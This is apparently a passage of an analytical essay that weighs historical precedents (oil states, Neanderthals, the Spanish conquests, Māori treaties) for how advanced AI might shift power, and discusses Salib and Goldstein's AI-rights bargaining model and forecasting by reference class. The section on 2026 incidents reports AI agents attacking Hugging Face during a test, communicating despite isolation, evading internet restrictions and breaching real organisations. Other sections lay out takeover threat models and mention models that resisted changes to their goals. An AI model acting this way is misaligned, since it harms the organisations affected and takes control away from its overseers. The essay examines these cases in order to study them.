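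Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes states less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such countries may have been authoritarian for other reasons. They followed individual countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on resources did not make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered in 2014 that the harm appeared only after about 1980, once governments had taken their oil industries from foreign companies and kept the money themselves. If they are right, the harm depends largely on who collects the income. Private companies currently collect most of the revenue from AI, so the danger to democracy might be greater if a government took over that revenue.

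Particular countries show how varied the results can be.

- In Equatorial Guinea, companies found large oilfields in the 1990s. Average income became one of the highest in Africa, but most people stayed poor, and the president who took power in 1979 kept it.
- In Qatar, citizens make up little more than a tenth of the population. The economy hardly needs their labour, yet they get free health care and schooling and well-paid government jobs. They have little say in how the country is run.
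- In Norway, voters and courts controlled the government long before companies found oil in 1969. The state saves most of its oil revenue in a public fund and spends only a small part each year.

Qatar does not entirely fit Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Migrant workers do most of the work there but receive far less than citizens, so how well people are treated does not always match how much the economy needs them. Legal status and the ability to cause trouble also matter. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in extra spending. But Qatar does fit their central worry, because citizens who live comfortably at the ruler's discretion have little power if he changes his mind.

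Norway is a more hopeful case, because oil money did not weaken the institutions that people had already built. But it is an incomplete test, since Norwegians still work and pay high taxes, so the state still needs them. No oil state has managed without human workers, officials and soldiers, even if it hires many of them from abroad. Bahrain's rulers recruited foreigners into the security forces, partly because they did not trust local Shia Muslims to serve in them.

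Kulveit and colleagues add that failures in one part of society can spread to others. For instance, AI companies could use their profits to influence legislation, which could then increase their profits. Oil companies have often done the same. But companies also lobby against one another, and a scandal can turn voters against an industry, so an industry's profits and influence don't necessarily keep growing.

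The last claim is that the drift could become permanent, until people can no longer secure even their own survival. There is no historical example of this. Oil income has usually been unreliable enough that governments have turned back to their taxpayers. Saudi Arabia introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, after oil prices had fallen. Income from AI might be steadier, which would give governments less reason to depend on taxpayers again. The oil states therefore make the early stages of the argument plausible but provide little evidence about whether the drift could become permanent.

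### Would people resist?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that such scenarios leave out politics. In his August 2026 paper, he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that would slow the decline. People in the scenario put up almost no resistance as catastrophe approaches, whereas the Luddites and the Swing rioters fought back, and the skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better at organising. Differences between countries could also disrupt the trend, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI quite differently.

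Jedlička adds that resistance could come before the technology does. When customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Beliefs about an AI breakthrough could likewise change events before it happens. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to an expected breakthrough become strong enough to redirect the development of AI, which might prevent the breakthrough.

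But a forecast about AI can also help to justify dismantling an institution. Farrell and Shalizi describe a conversation shortly after the 2024 election with someone close to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. Asked whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security, this person said it was no problem, because AI as capable as people would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to cut most of those jobs anyway.

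Jedlička argues persuasively that a smooth decline is unlikely, but he does not show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites and the Swing rioters both lost. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to contain a revolt, and he offers no evidence that they could not. He also accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that a gradual decline might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Strikes lose their force once employers no longer need the strikers, so the timing of resistance may matter more than its size.

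### Adapting institutions first

The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed 386 technology experts around the world, who had less faith in popular resistance. Within ten years, 82 per cent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and important social systems. Fifty-six per cent thought that, once AI is much more advanced, it will influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. When asked how resilient people will be to a change on that scale, 45 per cent answered "a little" or "not at all", and about half were more hopeful.

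Many of the experts wrote that most people will accept the influence of AI and feel no need to be resilient. This view is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' paper than to Jedlička's. But these are only opinions, from people who chose to answer and who may overrate the technology they work on. The experts split almost evenly on whether people will be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI, the reverse, or both equally.

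They recommend an "institutions-first" approach, because individuals cannot cope alone with systems that others design and that they cannot inspect. A person who loses a loan to a faulty program needs a court or regulator that can examine the program, and mental toughness will not help much. The Imagining the Digital Future Center lists independent safety audits before release, a right to contest automated decisions, labels for AI-generated material, and areas of work that employers reserve for humans. Some experts would also change taxes to discourage firms from replacing people.

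The history of print supports putting institutions first, but it also suggests caution about whom they serve, because the earliest controls on the press protected popes and monarchs. A tax on AI could slow the replacement of workers and support those who lose their jobs. But if it raised enough to become the government's main source of money, the government would depend on AI companies much as Qatar depends on gas. Norway's example suggests putting the money into a fund that voters control while the state still needs voters.

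## Encounters between peoples and species of unequal power

Runciman counts states and companies as artificial agents, but they still need people to carry out their decisions. Some writers expect advanced AI to pursue goals without needing people in this way. They consider tractors and printing presses poor precedents because neither has goals, so they look instead at meetings between agents, such as modern humans and Neanderthals, or Spanish soldiers and the empires of the Americas. The people already there had to deal with the newcomers' goals as well as their tools.

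### The second-species argument

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes what he calls the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise, by accident, to the human lineage. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide about forests and hunting. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their own future after building machines more intelligent than themselves.

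Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, set out the reasoning as four premises in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020):

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only a "significant chance" that all four premises come true if people make no concerted effort to prevent it. Premise 1 also describes AI more capable than advanced AI, which need only do most paid cognitive work.

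At the end of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo writes that he is most confident of premise 1, then 4, then 3, and least confident of premise 2, judging each on the assumption that the ones before it are true. Suppose, with invented figures, that premises 1 to 4 have probabilities of 95, 60, 70 and 80 per cent when judged this way. The probability that all four are true is then 32 per cent. Becoming certain of premise 1 would raise that only to 34 per cent, while becoming certain of premise 2 would raise it to 53 per cent.

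The comparison with other species also depends on premise 2. A machine could be extremely intelligent and still only answer questions, in which case we could learn very little from the fate of gorillas. Ngo concedes that his arguments about AI goals may rely too heavily on human psychology. He writes that humans came to dominate the planet through both intelligence and a relentless drive to survive and thrive, and a machine might lack that drive.

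AI Impacts lists another objection, that humans dominate other species because they store and share knowledge through culture, not because each individual is so clever. This is probably right about humans, but it is not very comforting, because present AI systems learn from most of what people have written, and developers can copy what one system learns to any number of others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that "chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He calls this second-species argument "very far from airtight" but still uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

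Ngo also borrows an analogy from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within the next century. People would prepare even if they doubted that the message was real or that the aliens were hostile. The analogy is a good reason to study the argument, though Ngo warns against using it to justify major effort on a risk far below 1 per cent.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. Modern humans had spread through Eurasia by about 45,000 years ago, and Neanderthals probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, according to *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*. The two groups therefore overlapped for roughly 5,000 years.

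Neanderthals and modern humans also had children together. *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, a study of more than 300 ancient and modern genomes, traces nearly all the Neanderthal DNA in later humans to one long period of mixing between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024) puts the Neanderthal share in people without recent African ancestry at 1 to 2 per cent, and *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* puts it at 2 to 3 per cent. Some groups mixed again later. A man from a cave in Romania and four people from a cave in Bulgaria, who lived 40,000 to 44,000 years ago, probably had Neanderthal ancestors 10 to 20 generations earlier.

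Researchers disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared. They have proposed bad luck in small populations, a changing environment, competition with modern humans, and absorption through interbreeding. Several of these could have acted together.

Absorption needs surprisingly little immigration. If newcomers make up a fraction $m$ of a population in every generation, the share of the original ancestry left after $t$ generations is

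$$(1-m)^t.$$

If interbreeding with modern humans replaced 1 per cent of the Neanderthal gene pool each generation ($m$ = 0.01), less than 2 per cent of the original Neanderthal ancestry would be left after 400 generations, or about 10,000 years. But Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues, in *Reconstructing the genetic history of late Neanderthals* (2018), found no recent modern-human ancestry in five of the last Neanderthals. Five individuals are too few to rule out absorption, though it looks unlikely to be the main explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance.

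Modern humans could have displaced Neanderthals through competition, without fighting them. Ecologists hold that two species cannot share exactly the same niche indefinitely in a uniform environment. If the two populations started out equal and modern humans increased by 2 per cent more per generation, they would outnumber Neanderthals fifty to one after 5,000 years. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* describes Neanderthals as scattered in fragmented groups, which would have made them vulnerable anyway. It also reports that nobody has substantiated direct confrontations between the two species.

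This case partly supports the second-species argument, because it is evidence that one population can displace another without planning to. AI firms that outbid people for land and energy could do the same. But the case does little to show that the more intelligent species wins, since archaeologists disagree about whether modern humans were more intelligent.

### The Spanish conquests

In 1520, barely two decades after Europeans learned of the American mainland, a few hundred Spaniards were at war with the Aztec empire. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, used their campaign in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) to argue against the view that an AI would need godlike powers, or more strength than everyone else combined, to take over the world.

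Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace. He then defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and recruited its survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlán, in the summer of 1520. He returned the next May with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and took the city. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He ambushed and captured the Inca emperor at their first meeting and then ruled through puppet rulers, though resistance lasted until 1572.

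Kokotajlo thinks that better technology played an important part in these victories but does not fully explain them. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He also credits the Spaniards' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests. He therefore thinks an AI with a modest lead in such skills might win by advising one group of humans against another, and end up as the real ruler.

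Historians usually put more emphasis on disease and local allies. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall ranks epidemics and divisions among native peoples first, followed by steel weapons. By Kokotajlo's own figures, at most one in 80 of the soldiers besieging Tenochtitlán was Spanish. Most of the others came from cities such as Tlaxcala that had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, so the war was partly a revolt that the Spaniards joined and later took over. Smallpox had also spread through Mexico before the final siege.

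The evidence for Spanish cunning is also problematic because much of it comes from the conquerors. In *The Aztec Empire*, an article in an undergraduate history journal, Gardiner points out that they presented their campaign as a just war and the native peoples as childlike.

After readers raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the limit after reading three histories. In his June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says his overall opinion has not changed. His best evidence is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with about a thousand men and no help from epidemics. But Albuquerque wanted harbours rather than an empire, and he failed to take Aden in 1513. In tropical Africa, where malaria killed Europeans, they mostly stayed on the coast until the late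 nineteenth century.

The conquistadors also failed more often than Kokotajlo suggests. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Kokotajlo is probably right that an attacker does not need overwhelming power, but he should have kept that claim limited to times of chaos and disruption.

### Peoples who kept their independence or won terms

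Conquest was not inevitable even when the newcomers were much better armed. In 1853 an American squadron arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, to demand that Japan open its ports. By 1858 Japan had signed treaties that fixed its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. A civil war followed, but no foreign army invaded. The new Meiji government copied Western armies, factories and legal codes, and sent many of its leaders abroad for nearly two years to study them. Japanese courts gained jurisdiction over foreigners in 1899, and Japan regained control of its tariffs in 1911. By then it had colonized Korea.

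Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia signed a treaty with Italy in 1889 whose Italian text, unlike the Amharic, made his country a protectorate. When he rejected the Italian version, Italy invaded. At Adwa in 1896, perhaps 100,000 Ethiopians defeated an Italian army of under 20,000, using modern rifles that Menelik had bought from Italy and its rivals. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that year, but invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas and occupied the country until 1941.

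The Treaty of Waitangi shows how terms can outlast the conditions that produced them. When Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed it in 1840, Māori outnumbered Europeans in New Zealand by about forty to one. The chiefs gave up sovereignty in the English text, but in the Māori text they gave up a lesser right to govern and kept their chieftainship. By 1858 there were more settlers than Māori. The colonial government fought wars in the 1860s and confiscated more than a million hectares of Māori land, and in 1877 a judge called the treaty "a simple nullity". In 1975 Parliament set up a tribunal to hear claims under it. Governments have since apologised and paid more than NZ$2 billion, a small part of what Māori lost.

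Japan and Ethiopia had time to acquire the newcomers' weapons and could play rival powers against one another. The Aztecs had two years and faced a single group of Europeans. Māori had muskets, but settlers kept arriving until they were the majority. A century later, Māori recovered some of what they had lost because they were by then citizens of the same state, with votes and lawyers, and enough other New Zealanders agreed that the Treaty of Waitangi should still apply.

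People facing advanced AI might also be able to play rivals against one another, since several companies and countries develop it, and they could use AI systems to defend themselves. But unlike Menelik's rifles, which worked for whoever held them, an AI system that pursues its own goals might not work for the people using it. People could also have much less time to respond, because a developer can add copies of a model far faster than settlers could cross an ocean.

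### How AI differs from a foreign people

Unlike the Aztecs, who did not design the Spanish, AI developers choose what a system learns from, test it and retrain it if they dislike the result. This gives them more influence over it than any people has had over an invader. In this respect the best precedent may be the dog, which people bred for tameness over thousands of years, though dogs never became more capable than their breeders. The usual reply is that training rewards behaviour and does not write goals directly into a system, so a system can behave well in training for reasons its developers did not intend. Design is still an important difference, and it makes the conquests a worse guide to AI when its developers can tell what goals it has.

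AI systems also learn from human writing, so they start out with our languages and moral ideas, while Cortés needed interpreters. This might make their goals more like ours. But a shared culture did not stop the conquistadors from fighting one another, and knowing how people think can also help in deceiving them.

Another objection is that evolution gave humans a drive to survive, whereas nobody has to give one to an AI. The standard reply is that an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein cite experiments in which models have already resisted attempts to change their goals. This reply works only if the AI has long-term goals. A system with a ten-minute task and no goals beyond it has little reason to resist being switched off.

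Finally, AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, which is the basis of Chakraborty's "conditional mutualism". This gives a capable AI a good reason not to destroy human society while the dependence lasts, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI will treat people well. The Spaniards in Mexico depended on local people for food and labour, and responded by forcing them to work.

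### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted on outside computer systems without permission, which provides some direct evidence about agency in present systems. In the largest incident, on 11–13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

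On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot, which was one reason for the company's second pause.

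These incidents count against the view that AI systems are passive summaries of human writing, because the agents took steps that nobody had approved, and in the Hugging Face case hundreds of them cooperated. A controlled test suggests that faulty test settings are not the only cause of such behaviour. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the released model would do this.

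The incidents are much weaker evidence for the large-scale goals in premise 2. People had given the agents their tasks, some of which were to break into computers. METR judged that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked. Getting a good score is a far narrower goal than controlling humanity's future. In the misconfigured tests, a model may also have mistaken a real organisation for part of the exercise.

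Cortés's defiance of the governor of Cuba may be a better comparison with advanced AI than his conquest of the Aztecs. The governor sent him to explore and trade, then could not call him back. An agent can cause great harm by overstepping a limited assignment, even if its original goal came from someone else.

### Salib and Goldstein's terms

If capable AIs appear with goals that conflict with people's, people will have to control them, fight them or negotiate with them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should make agreements possible by letting such AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They have in mind systems roughly as capable as humans, too strong for people to control reliably but too weak to be sure of winning a war.

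They begin with current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. An owner gains by shutting down or retraining a system that pursues the wrong goals, and the police and courts would back the owner. The AI in turn gains by preventing this. Salib and Goldstein call either side's move an attack and give the outcomes illustrative values:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
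| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, attacking earns 1,000 and holding back earns nothing. If the other side holds back, attacking earns 5,000 and holding back earns 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything.

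A right not to be deleted would help only in some cases. Humans could then make the AI work for them but would have to treat it better. The AI would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and humans would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if the total is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans would have to give something up to keep it.

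Both sides gain from contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Nobody could enforce a single contract not to attack, because no court would remain after a successful attack, but ordinary courts could enforce millions of small contracts. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a surprise attack. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue protects it from threats. In a summary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein note that companies and states already hold similar private rights. They would not give AIs the right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private.

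Their sum treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. They write that discounting the future would simply require more trades, but that isn't always so. If each trade is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, an endless series is worth only

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta},$$

which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the value of trade can shrink by about 20 per cent a year and peace still pays. With one trade a year, it can shrink by only 0.06 per cent. Their proposal therefore needs trade to be frequent or very valuable, and both sides must expect it to last.

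Trust matters too, because mutual attack remains a possible outcome even when trade is worth more. Let $V$ be the total value of trade to each side. Using their other payoffs, a side should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is greater than

$$\frac{1{,}000}{V-4{,}000}.$$

If $V$ is 5,001, that chance must be above 99.9 per cent, but if $V$ is 24,000, 5 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein think the long-run gains from trade would be enormous, in which case a little trust would be enough. They also suggest that granting the rights would itself signal that humans intend to cooperate.

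### What happens when people have little to trade

The main objection is that humans may run out of things to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose would then stop protecting anyone. They reply that comparative advantage could keep human work valuable to AIs long after AIs become better at everything. But the case of horses shows that comparative advantage guarantees only that the work has some value, not that it is worth the land and energy the worker needs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger if AIs are short of energy, and suggest that capable AIs might solve it by building fusion reactors.

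Those who argue that trade brings peace cite Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, which have had less religious violence, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But trade did not protect Māori farmers in the Waikato, who grew much of Auckland's food in the 1850s. The colonial government invaded in 1863 and confiscated their land, which settlers valued more than trade with Māori.

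AIs might also use their earnings to become strong enough to win a war against humans. Salib and Goldstein answer that even a likely winner may prefer peace, because war destroys resources. In their example, war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, and both would gain by splitting the 20 per cent that peace would save. But if the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, it can expect 72 per cent from war, while humans can expect 8. A peaceful bargain is still possible, but humans would get at most 28 per cent. Salib and Goldstein would withdraw the rights of AIs that use their wealth to become more dangerous, which could slow the shift in power if people can detect it in time.

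Other proposals would give AIs more. *Against Coercion* (2026) would make an AI the permanent owner of its own weights (the numbers that training produces) and of the computing power it needs to exist. It argues that AIs would keep to such a contract partly because the contract would protect them from one another. That gives AIs a reason to have laws among themselves, but not necessarily to include humans in them. Permanent ownership would also make a dangerous system hard to switch off. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests a way around this problem, because an AI can go offline for a while without permanent harm. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) also argues that AI rights can be reconciled with safety, in its case through due process.

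Lawmakers have so far moved in the opposite direction. Idaho and Utah have laws that deny AI legal personhood, so a court there could not treat an AI as a party to a contract unless the legislature changed the law.

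## How far any precedent can be trusted

People who think trade keeps the peace cite Indian cities, and their critics can cite the invasion of the Waikato. Many precedents for AI similarly support forecasts on both sides, so it helps to know what makes an argument from a past case good or bad.

### When an analogy is a good one

In an argument from analogy, we see that two things are alike in some known respects and that one has a further feature, and we conclude that the other probably has it too. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does.

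Counting likenesses is not a sound way to grade arguments from precedent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" between lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do. Makrehchi lists ten parallels between industrialisation and AI, including cheaper output, concentrated ownership and damage to the environment. Even if all ten are real, they do not show that wages will recover as they did in Victorian Britain, because some of them, such as pollution, had nothing to do with that recovery.

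The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two conditions for a good argument by analogy. In the past case, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference between the cases that would prevent it. The connection is usually causal, but it need not be. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and electric sparks and predicted that metal points would attract lightning, without knowing why they attracted sparks. He was right, but he also wanted the prediction tested, writing "Let the experiment be made", and nobody can run that kind of experiment on a whole society.

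A difference between two cases can strengthen an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support life too. The analogy is stronger for Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer and so less like Antarctica, because cold makes life less likely. Similarly, today's rich countries differ from the Britain of 1800 in having elections and public schools, which makes them more likely to adapt successfully.

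The history of electric power supports one inference about AI that passes Bartha's test. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work, so firms will probably gain little from present AI systems until they reorganise too. The same seems to be true in software, where the work around coding limits the gains, and present systems still leave most of the reorganising to people. The inference does not extend to the forty-year delay, which also depended on the price of electricity and the end of mass immigration, and it does not clearly extend to advanced AI, which might do the reorganising itself.

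The common inference that advanced AI will create as many jobs as it destroys, because earlier machines always have, fails the test. It meets the first condition, since people got the new jobs because machines could not do them. But advanced AI would largely remove that cause. The conclusion might still be true, but it would need a separate argument.

Some analogies are meant to show only that an idea deserves investigation. Charles Darwin thought that the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable in "some very slight degree", enough to justify testing it against the facts. Comparing humans with gorillas can support research on controlling AI in the same way, without supporting any particular probability of disaster.

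### Hanson and Yudkowsky on reference classes

A forecaster who uses past cases has to decide which ones to include, and the difficulty of choosing this set, or reference class, is called the reference-class problem. In 2008 Robin Hanson argued about this problem with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expected a self-improving machine to overtake humanity very quickly.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways of forecasting. Taking the inside view means imagining how a project will unfold step by step, and taking the outside view means looking up how similar projects turned out. Hanson thought that people rely too much on the inside view and forget how quickly small errors in a long story add up. In *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008), he therefore compared a possible singularity with the four times he thought growth had jumped to a faster mode,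 with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred that a fifth jump would be well overdue within a century.

Hanson also suggested that those who started a new mode had gained a smaller advantage each time, partly because people had become better at copying one another and depended on one another over larger areas. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much compared with the rest of Western Europe. He therefore thought it unlikely that one AI in a basement could take over the world within weeks.

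Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (November 2008) that putting self-improving AI under the same label as farming and industry almost assumes the conclusion. Grouping these events makes sense only if a forecaster already believes they share a cause, so the outside view already contains an inside view. He preferred to reason directly from causes. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people, or from knowing that a poison in the plant stops nerves from working the muscles. One can make the second kind of prediction even if nobody has drunk hemlock before.

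In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip. Human engineers, whose brains always ran at the same speed, had produced the trend. If much faster minds took over the work, he expected progress to speed up, however long the old trend had lasted. He claimed to know only the direction of the change and gave no date or growth rate.

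Atomic physics offers a good example for his side. In December 1938 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus would together be lighter than the original by about a fifth of the mass of a proton. By $E = mc^2$, that missing mass accounts for the 200 million electronvolts that each split releases. From this calculation they knew the size of the new energy source more than six years before Hiroshima. No one could have predicted it from a thousand years of data on chemical explosives. But they couldn't work out from the calculation whether anyone could build a bomb, or how soon.

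*Abstraction, Not Analogy* (November 2008), Hanson's best reply, argues that all reasoning, including reasoning about causes, uses abstractions, which keep some features of a thing and ignore the rest. Someone packing a hammer needs to know its volume and weight, while someone holding it up in a thunderstorm should care about its length and whether it conducts electricity. An abstraction should be judged by whether it has proved useful for the purpose. Hanson took his abstractions from the economics of growth, which thousands of researchers had tested against real economies for decades. Yudkowsky's central concept, a general power of "optimization", had no such record.

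Yudkowsky's best answer came later, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, where he described what he called "reference class tennis". One critic had placed the intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never once been right. Hanson's class of growth accelerations suggests instead that a new world is nearly due. If the two classes give probabilities $a$ and $b$, and a forecaster gives the first a weight of $w$, the combined forecast is

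$$P = wa + (1-w)b.$$

If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 60 per cent (an invented figure), the forecast can be anything from 0 to 60 per cent, depending on $w$. Past frequencies do not determine $w$, so choosing it requires an argument about which class shares AI's causes. In the discussion of the same post, Hanson agreed that inside and outside views form a continuum, and said that the real issue was how well grounded each side's abstractions were.

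Neither man's record since 2008 settles the matter. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky mocked the hope that a computer program would think because it was built as a network, like a brain. He was right that one likeness does not guarantee another, but neural networks became the basis of today's AI, and a later commenter wrote that the passage had "aged poorly". Hanson warned about this kind of mistake. But he expected engineers to copy human brains into computers before they could design equally capable minds, which looks unlikely now. His class has only four members, and Yudkowsky's objection to it is strong, so the class is decent evidence that growth can accelerate again, but much weaker evidence about when it will or who would gain.

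### How often technology jumps

The research group AI Impacts built a larger reference class of 38 trends to learn how often technical progress is abrupt. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) includes trends such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, using their own ideas and suggestions from the public, so they treat the frequency they found as a loose upper limit.

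They measured a jump by how many years early it came. If a record rises from $x_0$ in year $t_0$ to $x_1$ in year $t_1$, and had been rising by $r$ a year before that, the size of the jump in years is

$$D = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0).$$

For example, if a record had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, the comparison used percentage growth instead.

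How far ahead of its time a technology seems can depend heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years early if ships had been growing steadily or exponentially. But the British warships used for comparison had been growing faster and faster, and if the trend is assumed to keep accelerating, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

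In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous pace. They include the first great pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Another five clearly caused jumps of ten to a hundred years. A further 48 appeared to cause jumps, but the trends were too noisy to be sure.

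Several base rates follow from the same data:

| Question | Answer for large, clear jumps |
|---|---|
| How many of the trends had at least one? | 12 of 38, or 32% |
| How likely is one in a given trend in a given year? | about 0.1% |
| How much of all progress came from them? | about 14% |

At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of a large jump in a given trend within 30 years is about 3 per cent. The starting estimate for whether AI will reach a particular level through a sudden jump should be nearer 14 per cent, because one jump can pass many levels at once. Both numbers are probably too high for an ordinary trend, given how AI Impacts chose its cases. But the yearly rate may be too low for modern times, since most of the jumps came after 1800 and some of the trends go back thousands of years. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately guesses that about 4 technologies in 50 have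 had a large, clear jump.

The survey gives little direct evidence about AI. It found no jump of even ten years' progress in chess programs or image recognition, but the chess data end in 2018 and the image recognition data in 2012. The link between jumps and changes in the speed of progress may matter more. Progress changed speed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. A sudden advance in AI might therefore signal faster progress to come, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

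### Technical jumps and social effects

A large technical jump can matter very little to society. The steamship Great Eastern never filled its holds, lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cable. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first Atlantic cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. A message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, and the cable failed within about a month.

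Important technologies can also arrive without a visible jump. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply around the time penicillin appeared, but they fell fastest slightly earlier. Penicillin was hardly more effective than the previous drug, though much less unpleasant to take. Printing also did not clearly put book production ahead of its earlier trend. Its main effect was to speed up growth, reducing the time output took to double from 104 years to 43.

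The survey also found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in particular features of a product, such as the size of a ship, compared with 0.7 in other measures, counting the less certain jumps. An AI benchmark score is arguably such a feature, so a sudden rise in one is weak evidence of a sudden change in the economy.

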